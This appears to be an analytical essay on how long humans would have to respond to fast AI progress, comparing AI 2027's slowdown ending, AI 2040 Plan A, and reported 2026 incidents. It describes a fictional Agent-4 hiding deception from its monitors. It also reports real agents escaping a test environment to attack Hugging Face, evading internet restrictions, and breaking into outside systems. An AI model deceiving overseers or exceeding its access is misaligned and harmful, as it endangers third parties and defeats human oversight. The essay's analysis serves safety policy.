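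Kokotajlo suspects that a late start could also lead to a fast takeoff. In December he wrote that if an AC takes many years to arrive, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of computing power by then. If computing power tripled every year, for example, a five-year delay would leave a company with 243 times as much. The first methods that work will probably use it wastefully, so AI researchers could make rapid progress just by finding more efficient ones.

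This could be true even if the model is right about early starts. A takeoff in 2027 might be fast because AI research turned out to be easy to automate, and one in 2037 because so many chips had accumulated by then. A delay would then give people more time to prepare without lengthening the response window. But Kokotajlo's argument depends on why the SC is late. If a shortage of chips or money causes the delay, less computing power accumulates in the meantime.

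The model also makes long windows look more likely than they are because it leaves out hardware automation. AI could design better chips, run factories and expand the whole economy, which would give companies more computing power than the model allows for. Lifland thinks this might make a substantial difference within a year. No new chip factory would be ready that soon, so the gains would have to come from existing factories or better designs. Hardware automation would mainly shorten takeoffs that last many years in the model, and the AI Futures Project says the model underestimates the chance of a takeoff shorter than ten years.

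Halstead adjusted for this by hand in the August update. He gave each run an upper limit on the time from AC to TED-AI, chosen at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave each run a 25% chance of a lower limit of six months, because real research has more steps than the model and some of them may take time however good the AI is. A 20-year takeoff therefore has a three in four chance of being shortened, and a two-month takeoff has a one in four chance of being extended to six months.

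## How much of a longer window could be used

Extra months between a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and superintelligence (ASI) help only if somebody can use them well. AI 2027 tries to describe a successful response in detail in its slowdown ending, which starts from the October vote. OpenBrain is short of time throughout that ending.

### What OpenBrain does with its months

After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but locks the memory that its half a million copies share, so they have to write to one another in English. Weaker models check the messages for lies. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise as before. When questioning copies separately exposes Agent-4's deception, OpenBrain shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't do much plotting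 without leaving a record. It also makes AI research only 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

OpenBrain spends October training a worse model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent is catching up. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President uses an emergency law in November to shut down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. DeepCent still catches up by December, with only a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power. In January 2028 the researchers finish Safer-2, the first model that is both transparent and aligned. Superintelligence arrives in April. Some staff beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain continues, even though AIs wrote most of its safety tests.

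OpenBrain takes three months to get from the vote to slow down to an aligned model, and the slowdown delays ASI by only four months. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it was a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for.

Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors tried for a while to write an ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to solve alignment. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because a longer slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to believe. Their failure is weak evidence that a longer slowdown can't happen, but it carries somewhat more weight because they had run about 25 tabletop exercises and wanted to find such an ending.

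### Why a rival limits a company acting alone

A company that stops improving its best model stays ahead only until its rival catches up. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind in 2025, and DeepCent narrows the gap to two months by stealing one of OpenBrain's models. A slower takeoff doesn't necessarily widen that gap, because a rival that catches up by copying ideas or stealing models may need the same two months whether the response window lasts five months or 22.

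But a developer that pauses loses less ground when progress is slower. Suppose OpenBrain stops improving its AI as soon as it has a SAR, while a rival two months behind continues at the pace OpenBrain would have kept. OpenBrain's progress multiplier stays at 25. The table shows new calculations of the rival's multiplier when OpenBrain resumes, using the 5.5-month window from the original takeoff forecast and the 22-month window derived from the December 2025 model with fixed chips.

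| Length of OpenBrain's pause | Rival's multiplier, 5.5-month window | Rival's multiplier, 22-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 25 | 25 |
| 4 months | 50 | 50 |
| 6 months | 310 | 90 |
| 8 months | Rival has ASI | 150 |
| 12 months | Rival has ASI | 350 |

OpenBrain loses its lead after two months in both the fast and the slow takeoff. If it pauses for six months, the rival's AI speeds up research 12 times as much as OpenBrain's in the fast takeoff, but less than four times as much in the slow one. After eight months in the slow takeoff, the rival still doesn't have a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and OpenBrain could try to recover by getting more chips or negotiating.

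A committee that knew it was in a slow takeoff could therefore fall behind for a while and still catch up. But it would have trouble knowing this, because the two takeoffs look the same until the multiplier has first doubled.

Slower progress might also lengthen the leader's lead. If every developer moved at a quarter of the speed, a rival two months behind would be eight months behind, assuming it still trailed by the same number of discoveries. In August 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which may understate the gap. A leading American company could have a closer domestic rival, but the US government can restrain that rival, as the President does in the AI 2027 scenario.

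### More months don't always mean more safety research

If every multiplier in Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast is halved, the window doubles to 11 months, but AI still does the same amount of research in it, which would take humans alone 114 years. Safety researchers who get the same help from AI as everyone else would therefore finish no more work in the longer window. The extra time helps with work that moves at human speed, such as checking results, debating in committee or drafting a law.

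It's different if the window is longer because research is harder than the forecasters thought. In their Case 2, people without AI would need about 620 years to get from SAR to ASI, and the window lasts 23 months. Safety researchers would then have done more than five times as much AI-assisted work by the time ASI arrives. How much that helps depends on whether alignment is harder too.

Safety work done by AI is useful only if people can trust it, which is why OpenBrain has to give up Agent-4 and accept a slower model. If Safer-1 speeds up alignment research 20-fold, as it does other AI research, two months with it equal a little over three years of ordinary work. That estimate may be too high, because people still have to read the experiment reports and argue about them at their usual speed before OpenBrain moves on.

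### How much time Plan A allows

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

In 80,000 Hours' *#253*, a podcast episode recorded later that month, Kokotajlo explained why he thinks a few months are far too short. An AI that understands its situation could hide its misalignment until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the problem, fix it and test again. They would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart a training run with a different design. Safe methods may also be slower than unsafe ones.

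Kokotajlo thinks that alignment will probably take more than a year and that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers alone. With a billion trustworthy human-level AIs thinking 100 times as fast as humans, a few years might be enough. Even if a decade of human research were enough, it would take six months at Safer-1's speed, three times OpenBrain's initial lead.

He offers these figures as judgements, and part of his case is that most things take more than three months. Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, is more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his view that companies can improve their safeguards incrementally, along with their models. Because companies release many versions, they don't have to get everything right the first time. Leike's approach works only if people can see failures and survive them, but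 Kokotajlo worries about failures that stay hidden until it is too late.

*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that lack of time isn't the only difficulty, because mistakes would be lethal. It gives the example of astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth and gave up the idea only when observations such as Galileo's forced them to. If alignment is like that, extra years without reliable feedback could leave researchers confident and wrong. That makes experiments on weaker systems valuable, since people can survive the mistakes, but it also makes the step to a much stronger system dangerous, however long people prepare.

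In Plan A, the longest pause comes just before the step from AI that matches the best human experts to superintelligence. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, that step takes only two months in the scenario if nobody intervenes. The pause begins in the mid-2030s and can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved. Companies also publish their research and let others inspect it, so rivals catch up. Nobody then has a lead to protect, which removes the limit that OpenBrain faces in the slowdown ending.

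Such an agreement would probably take a long time to prepare, because each country needs a way to check what the other's chips are doing. 80,000 Hours, summarising Kokotajlo's case, calls such checks feasible, since about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. But engineers still have to build and test the devices. If that took 18 months, for example, governments that began work when a SAR showed signs of misalignment would not finish within the 5.5-month window, but might just finish within a 22-month one. If they start years earlier, the length of the window matters much less, so for this response, having the superhuman coder arrive later could help more than a slower takeoff.

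A long pause that failed could also leave less time to respond than no pause at all. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the agreement collapsed, the companies might race again with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped. If the supply of chips tripled every year, that increase would take about two to four years. To prevent such a race, the plan has each country build its new data centres where the other could force their destruction, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada.

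Larsen accepts that building so many data centres is a good idea only if the inspections and the threat of destruction both work. The AI Futures Project thinks the obvious alternative, a complete ban on developing frontier AI, could plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race. It gives Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it happens.

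One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI as a race to superintelligence by 2028, as the plan seems to require. He thought that if they did, they would be more likely to take over the companies than leave them in private hands. A takeover might be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it wouldn't stop a foreign rival.

### How quickly companies reacted in 2026

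Several incidents in 2026 give some evidence of how long real responses take. From 11 to 13 July, agents in an OpenAI security test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

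Kokotajlo considers the attack an example of real-world loss of control. The actions were unauthorised, but they don't show the hidden, coherent misalignment that Agent-4 has in the story. METR found in its August investigation that the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to work out how the test was scored.

The next table compares OpenAI's reaction with the slowdown ending, where the dates are accurate only to the month.

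| Stage | Slowdown ending | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 1 month, from SAR to the memo | 9 days, from the start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery |
| Decide | About 1 month, from the memo to the vote | At most 29 days, from the discovery to the announcement of a pause |
| Fix | 3 months, from the vote to Safer-2 | At least 10 days, from the announcement to the restart of the largest run |

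The last two figures for OpenAI are limits because the pause began before the company announced it. The whole response took 48 days.

While a company detects a problem and decides what to do, the AI keeps improving, so that time uses up the response window. If the company then stops improving the AI while it works on a fix, the fix uses up its lead instead. In July and August, detection and decision took up to 38 days, which is almost a quarter of a 5.5-month window but only about 6% of a 22-month one. Kokotajlo expects repeated halts, so a company might have to go through this three times, which would take almost four of the 5.5 months. A slower takeoff would leave time for those repeated reactions, but the company would still need a lead or an agreement to cover the time spent on fixes.

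Hidden misalignment would probably take longer to detect. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. If an AI quietly did its alignment research badly, no outside victim would report it.

People outside the companies often waited much longer to learn of a problem. On 18 June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, and the government learned of it 12 weeks later, on 10 September. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, a delay of three to four months. These delays include both the time a company takes to notice a problem and the time it takes to tell anyone, but the effect on a government is the same. A 12-week delay would use up half of a 5.5-month window before officials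 could start to decide anything.

OpenAI's fix didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent in a training run got round a restriction on its internet access. By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and use with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI took at most five days to decide this time, compared with up to 29 in the summer. Companies can evidently learn to react faster, which supports Leike's view, but they had visible failures to learn from. The September incident also suggests that a restart date is a poor measure of how long a lasting fix takes.

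### What an extra year or two would allow

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for an "extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to taking in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

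An extra year or two would be three to six times as long as the time OpenBrain gains by slowing down. That would allow many rounds of responding to visible failures at the pace of July and August, and give governments more time to prepare the technology for inspections. But Kokotajlo thinks alignment alone will probably take more than a year, and Plan A allows a decade.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. An extra year before a SAR exists would help only with preparation, while a year after the evidence appears would lengthen the window. The later year is harder to arrange because every company close to the frontier would have to slow down together when each has the most to gain from continuing. Outside evaluators could speed up detection in either case, but only the coordination in Amodei's other two proposals would stop a rival from using up the extra time.

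METR's November assessment found that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast. Just by returning to its pace for most of 2025, Anthropic would stretch what is now a year's progress over 23 months. The additional 11 months are close to the one year at the low end of the extra time Amodei wants.

METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the assessment, so a careful outside check can take nearly half of a 5.5-month window. Evaluators who were already working there when a SAR arrived could presumably report sooner, since they would already know how the company worked.
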